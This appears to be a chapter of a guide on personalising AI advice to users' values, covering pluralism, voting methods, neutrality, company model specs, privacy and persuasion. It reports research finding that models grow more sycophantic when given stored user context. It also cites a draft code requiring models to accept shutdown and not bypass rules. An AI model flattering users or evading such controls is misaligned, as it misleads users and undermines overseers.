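How an assistant should handle a conflict between values depends on whose values conflict. A daughter who has to choose between her father and her career faces a conflict among her own values. Two users who disagree about family duty can each get their own advice. But a hundred employees who share a weekend rota all need the same version, because excusing one of them gives someone else an extra shift. A conflict between a user and the developer's rules is a separate matter, since it concerns what an assistant should refuse to do.

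### When one person's values conflict

In the invented profile used earlier, the daughter scores +0.9 for caring and +0.6 for achievement. An assistant could follow the higher score and advise her to decline the job. It could instead explain what she would lose either way and tell her that her answers lean slightly towards caring. Or it could ask her a question, such as whether her brother could be with their father during the week.

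Following the higher score is quick, and it works well when the gap is wide and little is at stake. Here the gap is only 0.3 points, so a slightly lower rating for a single portrait could have reversed the advice. Her scores would also be the same whether her father mainly wants company on Sundays or has three months to live, though moving away would be a much greater loss to her in the second case.

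Showing the trade-off lets her correct the assistant's picture of her situation. But she already knows that she is torn, so a list of considerations may not help her decide. The assistant helps more by pointing out something she may have missed, for example that she could probably find a similar job next year but could not get back her father's last months.

A question is worth asking the daughter if her answer could change the advice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support users' control over their own lives, includes a request for restaurant tips in a city that the user never names. No value profile could supply the city, and the daughter's profile can't show whether her father wants her to stay. A sensible assistant would ask her one or two questions, such as what her father wants, and then set out the trade-off. If she still wants a recommendation, it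 can tell her which option her priorities favour and that they favour it only slightly.

Sometimes the user has already settled the conflict. In another of the benchmark's requests, someone who is convinced that they should never travel more than five miles from their childhood home asks what to do about a career opportunity they would have to give up. The assistant can make sure they understand what they would lose, but it should not try to talk them out of the conviction.

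A person's values may also not be enough to settle some conflicts. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. The choice between them can still matter a great deal. If the job and staying at home were exactly equal for the daughter, an extra $500 a year would make the job the better option. If the extra money would not settle it, the options are not equal, and a gap of 0.3 on a questionnaire is no better a reason to choose.

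Chang suggests that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that she does not specify which kind of AI she means. The kind matters because a self-driving car often has no time to wait, whereas an AI adviser is already talking to the person who has to decide. Chang's proposal therefore suits the daughter's assistant, which can leave the choice to the daughter.

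### When each person can have their own answer

When users disagree, an AI can respect their differences in several ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. The table shows how an AI following each one would answer the question "Do adult children have a duty to look after their parents?"

| Form | What the AI does | Its answer |
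|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable views | "Some people think children owe their parents care in return for their upbringing. Others think it should be a free choice, or that the state should provide it." |
| Steerable pluralism | Adapts to a particular perspective or person | To a user who puts family first: "By your own priorities, yes, but paying for a good nurse could be one way of doing it." |
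| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Modelled on the Australian survey answers: "yes" about a third of the time, "no" a third, and "neither" a third |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large share of people agree with it. The developer has to decide where the range of reasonable answers ends. If it is too wide, a fringe view looks as respectable as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which would reduce this problem. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several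 views, whereas an earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to combine their answers.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that personalisation is a kind of steerable pluralism. As with demographic conditioning, a perspective as broad as "Catholic" or "Australian" can hide differences among the people it is supposed to represent. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to exclude, such as hatred of a particular group.

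Distributional pluralism suits simulations, such as testing a survey before paying to run it, but not personal advice. The daughter might be told one day that she has a duty to stay and the next day that she has none, and neither answer would be based on anything about her. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured how far models are from human opinion, but few have tried to train models to match its spread.

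For personal advice, a builder will mostly want steerable pluralism, and can use Overton pluralism when the profile is flat or the user has skipped the questionnaire. Both approaches leave disagreements between people unresolved, which is not possible when one decision has to apply to all of them.

### When people must share one outcome

Suppose the daughter takes the job, and her new employer uses an AI system to draw up the weekend rota for 100 staff. The system needs a rule for people who look after a sick relative. Under option A, they never work weekends. Under option B, they work half as many weekends as everyone else, and under option C, they work the same number. Sixty employees rate the three options 10, 7 and 0 out of 10, and the other forty rate them 0, 6 and 10.

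Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, offers many ways to combine these ratings. One is the Borda count, which here gives an option two points each time someone ranks it first and one each time someone ranks it second.

| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of first choices | 60 | 0 | 40 | A |
| Borda count | 120 | 100 | 80 | A |
| Average rating | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | B |
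| Lowest rating anyone gives | 0 | 6 | 0 | B |

The first two methods ignore how strongly people feel. Everyone ranks B second, so it would get 100 Borda points even if everyone rated it 1. The average takes strength into account. Replacing A with B lowers the rating by 3 points for each of the sixty and raises it by 6 points for each of the forty, a net gain of 60 points. Choosing the option with the highest minimum rating protects whoever would be worst off, and B is the only option that nobody rates at 0.

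An average makes sense only if a point means roughly the same for everyone. Suppose the forty are cautious raters who use only the bottom half of the scale and give 0, 3 and 5 for the same feelings. B's average falls to 5.4, so A wins. Centred value profiles cannot show whether this has happened, because they don't measure how strongly one person feels compared with another. Protecting the worst-off also requires comparing people. A profile rates broad values, so the system would first have to guess what each employee thinks of each rota.

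Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If nine of the sixty pretend that B is worth 0 to them, its average falls to 5.97 and they get A. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the median is more robust, because nobody can bring it closer to their own true rating by lying. But here the median rating is 10 for A and 7 for B, so using the median would still select A, the rota that the other forty rate at 0.

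### How training combines people's judgements

A developer who trains one model on many people's ratings combines those ratings, even if no one has chosen how to combine them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard way to learn a reward function from choices between pairs of answers behaves like a Borda count. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer, this method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative.

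Halpern and colleagues say that a Borda count favours compromises over answers that divide people. In the rota example, however, the Borda count picks A, which forty people rate at 0, over B, a compromise that everybody rates at 6 or more. With only these two groups, B always gets 100 points, and the more popular extreme gets more unless the groups are equal in size.

The result also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose the employer adds a clumsier wording of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, a first place is worth three points, a second two and a third one. A gets 180 points and B gets 200, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about weekends. Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially relevant to language models, because they can easily produce many versions of the same answer.

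How developers handle disagreement between raters can change a model's behaviour considerably. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85.3 per cent of cases. Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

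| What the models learned from | Change in toxicity, compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that discarding it weakens training. The result for models trained only on cases of full agreement is poor evidence for this, because raters agreed on only about 15 per cent of cases, so those models had much less to learn from. Comparing the average rating with one person's rating is a better test, since both give the model one score per answer. The average did much better than the single rating, and almost as well as keeping every rating.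 An average of 2 and 5 still reflects the rating of the person who was offended, which a majority vote can discard.

The choice of raters mattered too, but less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The study covers one sensitive subject in two countries, and under-represents conservatives and older people. It supports keeping disagreement in the training data, but does not show that doing so makes a model pluralistic, because it measured toxicity rather than the range of values the models expressed.

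### Choosing the method openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the method deliberately. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same set of answers, and a published rule combines the rankings before the model learns from them. They expect this to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate judgements on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

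The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, in a founding result of social choice theory, that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three respected methods produce three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Developers therefore have to defend their choice of voting method as well as the vote itself.

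Voting on principles can hide disagreement instead of resolving it. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, some people who asked for truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant unpopular views. Even if a large majority voted for "be truthful", whoever applied the principle would still have to choose between these meanings.

A more serious objection is that a fair procedure can produce a bad rule. Suppose 90 employees vote to give the ten newest staff every weekend shift. Everyone has one vote and the count is honest, but the result exploits the ten. Averaging people's ratings may not help them. If the 90 rate this rota at 10 and the ten rate it at 0, its average is still 9. Protecting the worst-off would rule it out, but that method gives a lot of power to anyone willing to exaggerate. In the original example, a single employee who rated B at 0 would remove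 its advantage over A and C.

Defenders of social choice can reply that a vote should choose only among acceptable options, so the employer should first exclude rotas that break the law or exploit someone. This is a good reply, but it means that something other than the vote determines what is acceptable. The result also depends on who can vote, and the sick relatives can't, although they have a lot at stake in the rota. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that some affected people, such as small children, would need others to represent them.

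### One shared agent or one for each person

People who disagree could also have separate AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. But they warn that AI systems with different goals may have to deal with one another and come into conflict.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. It compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

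| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | An agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes released in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

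In the fourth setting, groups arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did. This is perhaps the most worrying result for personal assistants, since a personal agent is supposed to stand up for its user's requests.

The causes varied. In the computing task, many agents did nothing when the team was large. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the meal and trip task, at least 94 per cent of the time agents sent the request to whichever agent made the booking, but that agent had seen it before booking in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Being able to message one another did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not (81.0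 against 69.5 per cent in the runs that allow a comparison).

The same could happen if the daughter and her brother each asked their own assistant to organise their father's care. Her assistant might cancel the Sunday nurse because her brother usually visits, before reading his assistant's message that he is away.

These failures are partly fixable. When the booking system made agents read their messages before confirming, 73.1 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded on a second run, compared with 45.5 per cent without the change. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's ordinary result. In the computing task, teams of four or eight did better than the single agent once an extra agent told them which jobs were most valuable. But each remedy worked in a particular setting, and assistants from different companies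 may not share a booking system or leader.

The agents in these tests had their users' requests but no value profiles, so the study does not show that personalisation itself makes groups worse off. Three of the four settings also measured success for the group as a whole, and a single agent could do well on such a measure while neglecting one person. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing systems are designed to satisfy one main user. An agent that serves everyone in a group therefore needs its own way to settle conflicts between them, as in the rota example.

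### Contested political questions

If the daughter asks whether the government should pay for the care of elderly people, an assistant could tailor its answer to her profile, but it would then tell people on each side of the debate that they are right. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that an AI should by default give an answer that people on all sides can accept. It proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. The developer asks people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view. Among the answers that all sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval.

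An answer that everyone hates is also balanced, so the formal version first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From those that remain, it picks the answer with the smallest gap between the sides. In the rota example, none of the three options can be discarded, and B has the smallest gap, with approval of 7 from one side and 6 from the other.

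Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea with 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 argue each side and write a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

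| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's answers were about as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. The balanced answer best met the standard of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Overall, each side's approval of it was less than 10 per cent lower than for an answer on their own side, so people may be willing to use a balanced assistant. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some people object to hearing the other side at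 all, and one participant wrote that there were not two sides on school vouchers.

The standard depends heavily on which sides count, because it gives each side equal weight whatever its size. In the rota example, it would still pick B if the groups numbered 99 and 1. This protects minorities, but it also makes recognition as a side very valuable. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, and warns that someone could plant false data to make a fringe view look popular. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by a method that guarantees representation to any large enough group with similar views. With four sides, a group would need a quarter of the population to have that guarantee, so smaller groups could still be left out.

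Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties alike preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, who gain from equal weight, and that people disagree about who has the power. This reply is weaker when the less powerful group is larger. In a dispute between many tenants and a few landlords, seeking equal approval from both sides gives each landlord far more influence than each tenant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it.

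Approval is also different from truth. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. They covered questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. If one side believes something false, an accurate answer may lose that side's approval. A builder who adopts the standard should therefore use it to decide how to present the competing values, and not change well-established facts to win approval.

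## Setting limits on how far an AI should follow its user's values

A value profile could change almost anything in an assistant's reply to the daughter. The assistant could adopt a gentler tone, say more about her father's illness, reverse its recommendation or describe his prognosis differently. If it can send email, it could turn down the job for her. These changes need different limits because she can ignore a badly judged tone, but not a false statement about her father's health or an email the employer has already read.

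### What a profile may change

Tone is the easiest case, because nobody suffers if one user gets blunt answers and another gets warm ones. The PVQ is a poor guide to tone, though, because someone who values achievement may still hate bluntness. The builder should ask users directly which tone they prefer. A cheerful reply to a reckless plan can make the plan look safer than it is, so a warm reply should state its warnings as plainly as a blunt one.

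The main purpose of a profile is to change a reply's emphasis. For a user who puts family first, the reply can open with her father and cover the salary in a sentence. But after years of such replies, she might rarely have read a good case for anything she ranks low. The assistant can prevent most of this by including the best point on the other side and never leaving out a fact that could change her decision. Kazeev and Phan count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest if they aim to win approval, so by their standard the second precaution is required.

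Recommendations may follow the profile when the decision is the user's own and reasonable people would decide it differently. Kazeev and Phan even call career guidance incompetent if it assumes that someone from a family-centred culture thinks like an individualist. It is harder to decide whether to follow the profile when the user could be seriously harmed. Suppose a man who ranks excitement first and personal safety last asks whether to go diving with a perforated eardrum. Advice based only on his scores would be to dive. But a low score for safety shows only that he cares less about danger than about other things, not that he would give up his hearing for one dive. The assistant should therefore advise him to wait and explain why, although one could defend following his scores because adults may risk their own health, as mountaineers do every year. It should leave the decision to him.

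An AI should make the same factual claims whatever its user's values are. The father's chances of recovery and the price of hiring a nurse do not depend on what his daughter values. The residency answer that misstated the user's circumstances broke this rule.

Philosophers of science use the idea of inductive risk to argue against separating facts from values so strictly. Whether to call an operation "safe" depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement, so two patients could reasonably disagree about whether the same operation is safe. The assistant can allow for this by giving both patients the same figure, such as a 2 per cent chance of complications, and letting their profiles affect only how much it says about that risk.

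Acts that affect other people need the tightest limit. The daughter's priorities are a good reason to look up flights home, but they don't authorise the assistant to cancel her father's nurse or tell her brother to move in. Lawyers and human assistants take their client's side, and an agent that weighed everyone's interests equally would be useless in a salary negotiation. The agent may therefore bargain hard for her, but it may not lie to the employer. It should have her instruction, not just an inference from her scores, before taking any step whose consequences someone else would bear.

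### From societal bounds to a floor

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for limiting personalisation in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*. They expected personalised models to be more useful and to reduce a few developers' control over what counts as good behaviour. But they warned that personalisation without limits could lead to mass profiling, reinforce people's biases and exploit vulnerable users. An earlier version of their work proposed three layers, in which governments would set limits that nobody could lift, organisations that provide a model would add their own, and users could adapt the model within those limits.

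The layers do not determine where the limits should lie, and Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues left that question open. A layer may also fail to serve the user. For example, if the daughter's current employer provides her assistant, the employer could add a rule against helping staff with job offers from competitors.

In a paper published in June 2026, Kazeev and Phan propose a set of limits they call a floor. Under this floor, an AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. When no answer meets all the conditions, it should refuse.

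Above the floor, they want AI to adapt a good deal, matching users' language, formality and dietary customs, and fitting its recommendations to users' values on genuine trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. A trade-off qualifies if no outside benchmark makes one side clearly correct and an AI could serve either side without going below the floor. The daughter's choice between her father and the job clearly meets both conditions.

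An AI should not help a user pay a bribe, even if the user thinks bribery is acceptable. Kazeev and Phan cite World Values Survey results in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. They regard such attitudes as a rational response to corrupt institutions rather than a defect of character. But they argue that an assistant that helped people make informal payments would strengthen the institutions that make those payments necessary.

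Kazeev and Phan's floor is less complete than it seems. They point out that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and treat this as proof that an AI cannot follow everybody's values. But by their own count, hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. If a father in one of them ranks obedience first and asks how to punish his son, an accurate, honest and lawful answer could still help him hit the boy. Requiring competence would not prevent this, because they let the user's goal determine what counts as success. The boy's protection would therefore depend on safety rules against lawful but harmful answers, which they say would remain. A builder who adopts the floor should add an explicit rule about harm to others.

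### Whether the limits are legitimate

Nobody voted for this floor, so a defender of democratic methods could say that it lacks the authority of norms that people negotiated together. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often supported discrimination. They add that current training is hardly democratic, because a model trained on "human preferences" reflects the preferences of whichever people were paid to annotate. If the floor is written down, critics can at least see what it says and object to it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with its reasons and to let affected communities challenge it.

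The comparison with current training is convincing. The comparison with a properly organised public vote is weaker, because such a vote would not depend on an annotation budget. The history of unjust majorities shows that voting is not enough, but it does not show that developers should decide instead. A community that challenges a published rule can still lose, because the company has the final say.

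Critics also call the floor a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but they argue that its parts differ from ordinary values because each can be judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for example, and competence against results. This is a good defence of accuracy, but it is weaker for lawfulness, which they define as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, because someone who puts loyalty to relatives above impersonal rules rejects that standard.

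The more radical objection is that any limits a developer sets, including these, impose the developer's own values on its users. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to trade off principles from companies' written rules against each other. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritised the principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of cases where the rules were ambiguous or contradicted themselves. If the limits followed from facts that every company could check, the models should have differed less. Some of the differences may be accidents of training, but they affect users either way.

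Public opinion gives the companies little support. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered American voters, which found agreement across both parties that the public should decide the future of AI, not Silicon Valley billionaires. However, Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, launched the organisation behind the poll, and few people would side with billionaires when a question is worded that way. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues. Even OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

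This objection supports letting adults change almost everything the law permits in their own affairs. A developer that refused to help the daughter put her career first would be substituting its idea of a good daughter for hers. But dropping a limit that protects other people does not make a developer neutral, because it lets one user impose her values on a child or a brother who never agreed to them. A user should usually be able to switch off a limit that protects only her, but not one that protects someone else.

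### What AI companies let users change

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values because instructions cannot cover every situation. What a user can change depends on the level of the rule, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Root-level rules come only from OpenAI. A user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, while guidelines are weak defaults that hints can override. The red lines on human safety and human rights in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) have not changed.

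The model's style now adapts to the user, but OpenAI treats an objective approach to questions as a stronger default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems likely to welcome it. On memory, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The model should also not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.

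A questionnaire profile is also partly an inference, because the daughter described herself but didn't ask for advice based on that description. The profile becomes an instruction once she tells the assistant to use it.

OpenAI's Model Spec also limits how far a model may act on what it thinks a user would want after more thought. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

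Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. Users can ask Claude to swear, give harsh feedback, or stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, as long as nothing suggests they are at risk. Businesses that build products on Claude can widen or narrow these permissions. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to treat honesty almost as strictly, and rules out even white lies. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. A profile could therefore affect Claude's advice about the job, but could not justify a comforting lie about the father's health.

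Microsoft's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published for comment in September 2026, is still a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document meant to guide the development of models from 2027. THE Journal (September 2026), in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", reported that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions limit what a model does more than what it advises. An agent working for someone who ranks achievement first would still have to give up on a booking if it could make the booking only by bypassing a restriction.

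### Profiles and sycophancy

A model can follow the daughter's priorities without being sycophantic, but a profile gives it more clues to what she would like to hear. The slight rise in sycophancy in PRISM-X came from training on ratings, which differs from storing information about one user.

Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of stored information about users, using two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. The study measured how often models were overly affirmative (agreement sycophancy) and how far they reflected the user's viewpoint (perspective sycophancy). Agreement sycophancy tended to rise when models had context about the user. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, including one of 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

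Some models became more agreeable even when the context did not come from a user. Synthetic context raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement sycophancy by 15 per cent, for example. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any earlier text in the prompt, whether or not it describes the user. Perspective sycophancy, however, increased only when a model could correctly infer the user's views.

The study included only 38 people, too few to estimate how large the effect would be for users in general, and the models behaved differently. It is also unclear how well the result applies to value profiles. A list of 19 scores contains no opinions for the model to repeat, so it might be safer than a memory profile, but a model could probably guess a lot about the politics of someone who ranks tradition first and tolerance last.

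A builder can test whether a value profile makes a model too agreeable by using questions where agreeing would be a mistake. Suppose a user writes that she will resign on Monday because her new contract is "practically certain". A good adviser would tell her to wait until she has signed it, whatever her values. The builder can give the model her message with her profile, with a stranger's profile and with no profile. If the warning disappears only with her own profile, the model is probably fitting its answer to what the profile suggests she would like. If it also disappears with the stranger's profile, the extra text alone may be responsible.

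### Persuasion through shared values

Advice that fits a person's values may also be harder to resist. An argument has to start from something the listener already accepts. If the daughter doesn't care about prestige, telling her that the job would bring it does little, but telling her that the salary would pay for a nurse appeals to her concern for her father. Both statements can be true and support the same decision. In Park and colleagues' study, participants similarly tended to prefer an adviser who used the participants' own values to argue for the opposite choice.

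In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied arguments from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who is persuaded awards the other person a symbol called a delta. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate which of Schwartz's 19 values each comment supported or opposed, then measured the distance between the values the two people expressed.

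In conversations about 135 posts, distance in the opening exchange did not significantly predict a delta, but greater distance over the whole conversation predicted a lower chance of one (coefficient −0.38). An increase of one standard deviation in the latter multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 0.68, which would reduce a commenter's chance of success from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

A second analysis compared the values that 704 commenters usually expressed in other discussions with those of the posters they replied to. People were slightly more likely to persuade posters whose values already resembled their own. A greater difference in values had an effect of −0.08, which would lower a 10 per cent chance of persuasion to 9.3 per cent. Successful commenters did not depart significantly further from their usual values than unsuccessful ones. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that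 successful commenters gradually emphasised values they shared with the poster, perhaps without planning to.

These results show that matching values and persuasion are associated, but not that the match caused the persuasion. Persuasion could instead have caused the match, because a poster who has changed her mind will probably express values closer to those of the person who convinced her, and the measure for the whole conversation includes her later comments. Successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments compared with 2.6 for unsuccessful ones, so shared values had more chances to appear. The researchers did not adjust for length because it may be part of how persuasion happens.

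Experiments offer better evidence of cause. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh cite work by Voelkel and Willer, who found that conservatives and moderates gave more support to progressive economic policies framed around patriotism, family or tradition. They also cite research showing that people seldom reframe arguments this way, even for a cash prize, because they don't think of it or don't know how. An assistant with a user's value profile would have neither difficulty and could reframe its arguments in every conversation. However, the forum study involved people and inferred their values from their writing, so it cannot show how much a questionnaire profile would add to an AI's influence.

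The danger depends largely on whose purpose the persuasion serves. If a recruitment firm pays the assistant's developer for every candidate who accepts a job, the sentence about the nurse becomes a sales technique, even though it is true. Developers should therefore keep profiles out of advertising, sales and political campaigning. In personal advice, the assistant can show how each option would serve the user's priorities, which gives her arguments on both sides.

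### Consent, correction and deletion

Users cannot agree to a profile if they don't understand what it does. Before the questionnaire, the builder should tell them which values it measures, which parts of the AI's answers the scores can change, who can see the scores and how long the company will keep them. PRISM-X's participants were wary of psychological profiling, so a vague sentence about "improving your experience" would not tell users what they most want to know.

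Disclosure should continue after the first day. Under OpenAI's rules, according to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should explain accurately how it used context. A button that shows the answer without the profile would work better than an explanation, because the daughter could compare the two answers. The assistant should also keep her scores out of anything it writes to other people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this.

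Users should be able to change any score in their value profile and see which entries they supplied and which the system inferred. If they ask to switch the profile off, the system should do so at once.

How hard it is to delete a user's information depends on where it went. Scores that a system adds to each prompt are easy to erase. Any component trained on one person's ratings must also be deleted, along with any memories in which the assistant noted that she puts family first. OpenAI tells its models not to claim that they have deleted or forgotten something unless they know they have, so confirmation of the deletion should come from the software that manages the data.

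The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies. For a personal assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to give. People can also ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected and, in many cases, have it erased. The company normally has a month to respond.

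Some scores in a value profile may count as this kind of data while others don't. A high rating for achievement is probably not a philosophical belief in the legal sense, but a rating for tradition could reveal religious belief, because Schwartz's definition of tradition includes keeping up religious customs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can qualify even if it reveals a protected fact only indirectly, so a builder would be wise to treat the whole profile as sensitive. California's privacy law also classes religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive, but it mostly lets people restrict the use of such data afterwards instead of requiring their permission first.

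European law also requires consent to be freely given. A company will struggle to show that it was if people must fill in the questionnaire before they can use even an ordinary assistant. An employer will find it harder still, because staff may be afraid to say no.

The daughter's consent does not cover her father, and he has not given his own. His diagnosis is health data, which has the same special protection. KIberblick advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory. The assistant can use his diagnosis to answer her question about the job without saving it to her profile.
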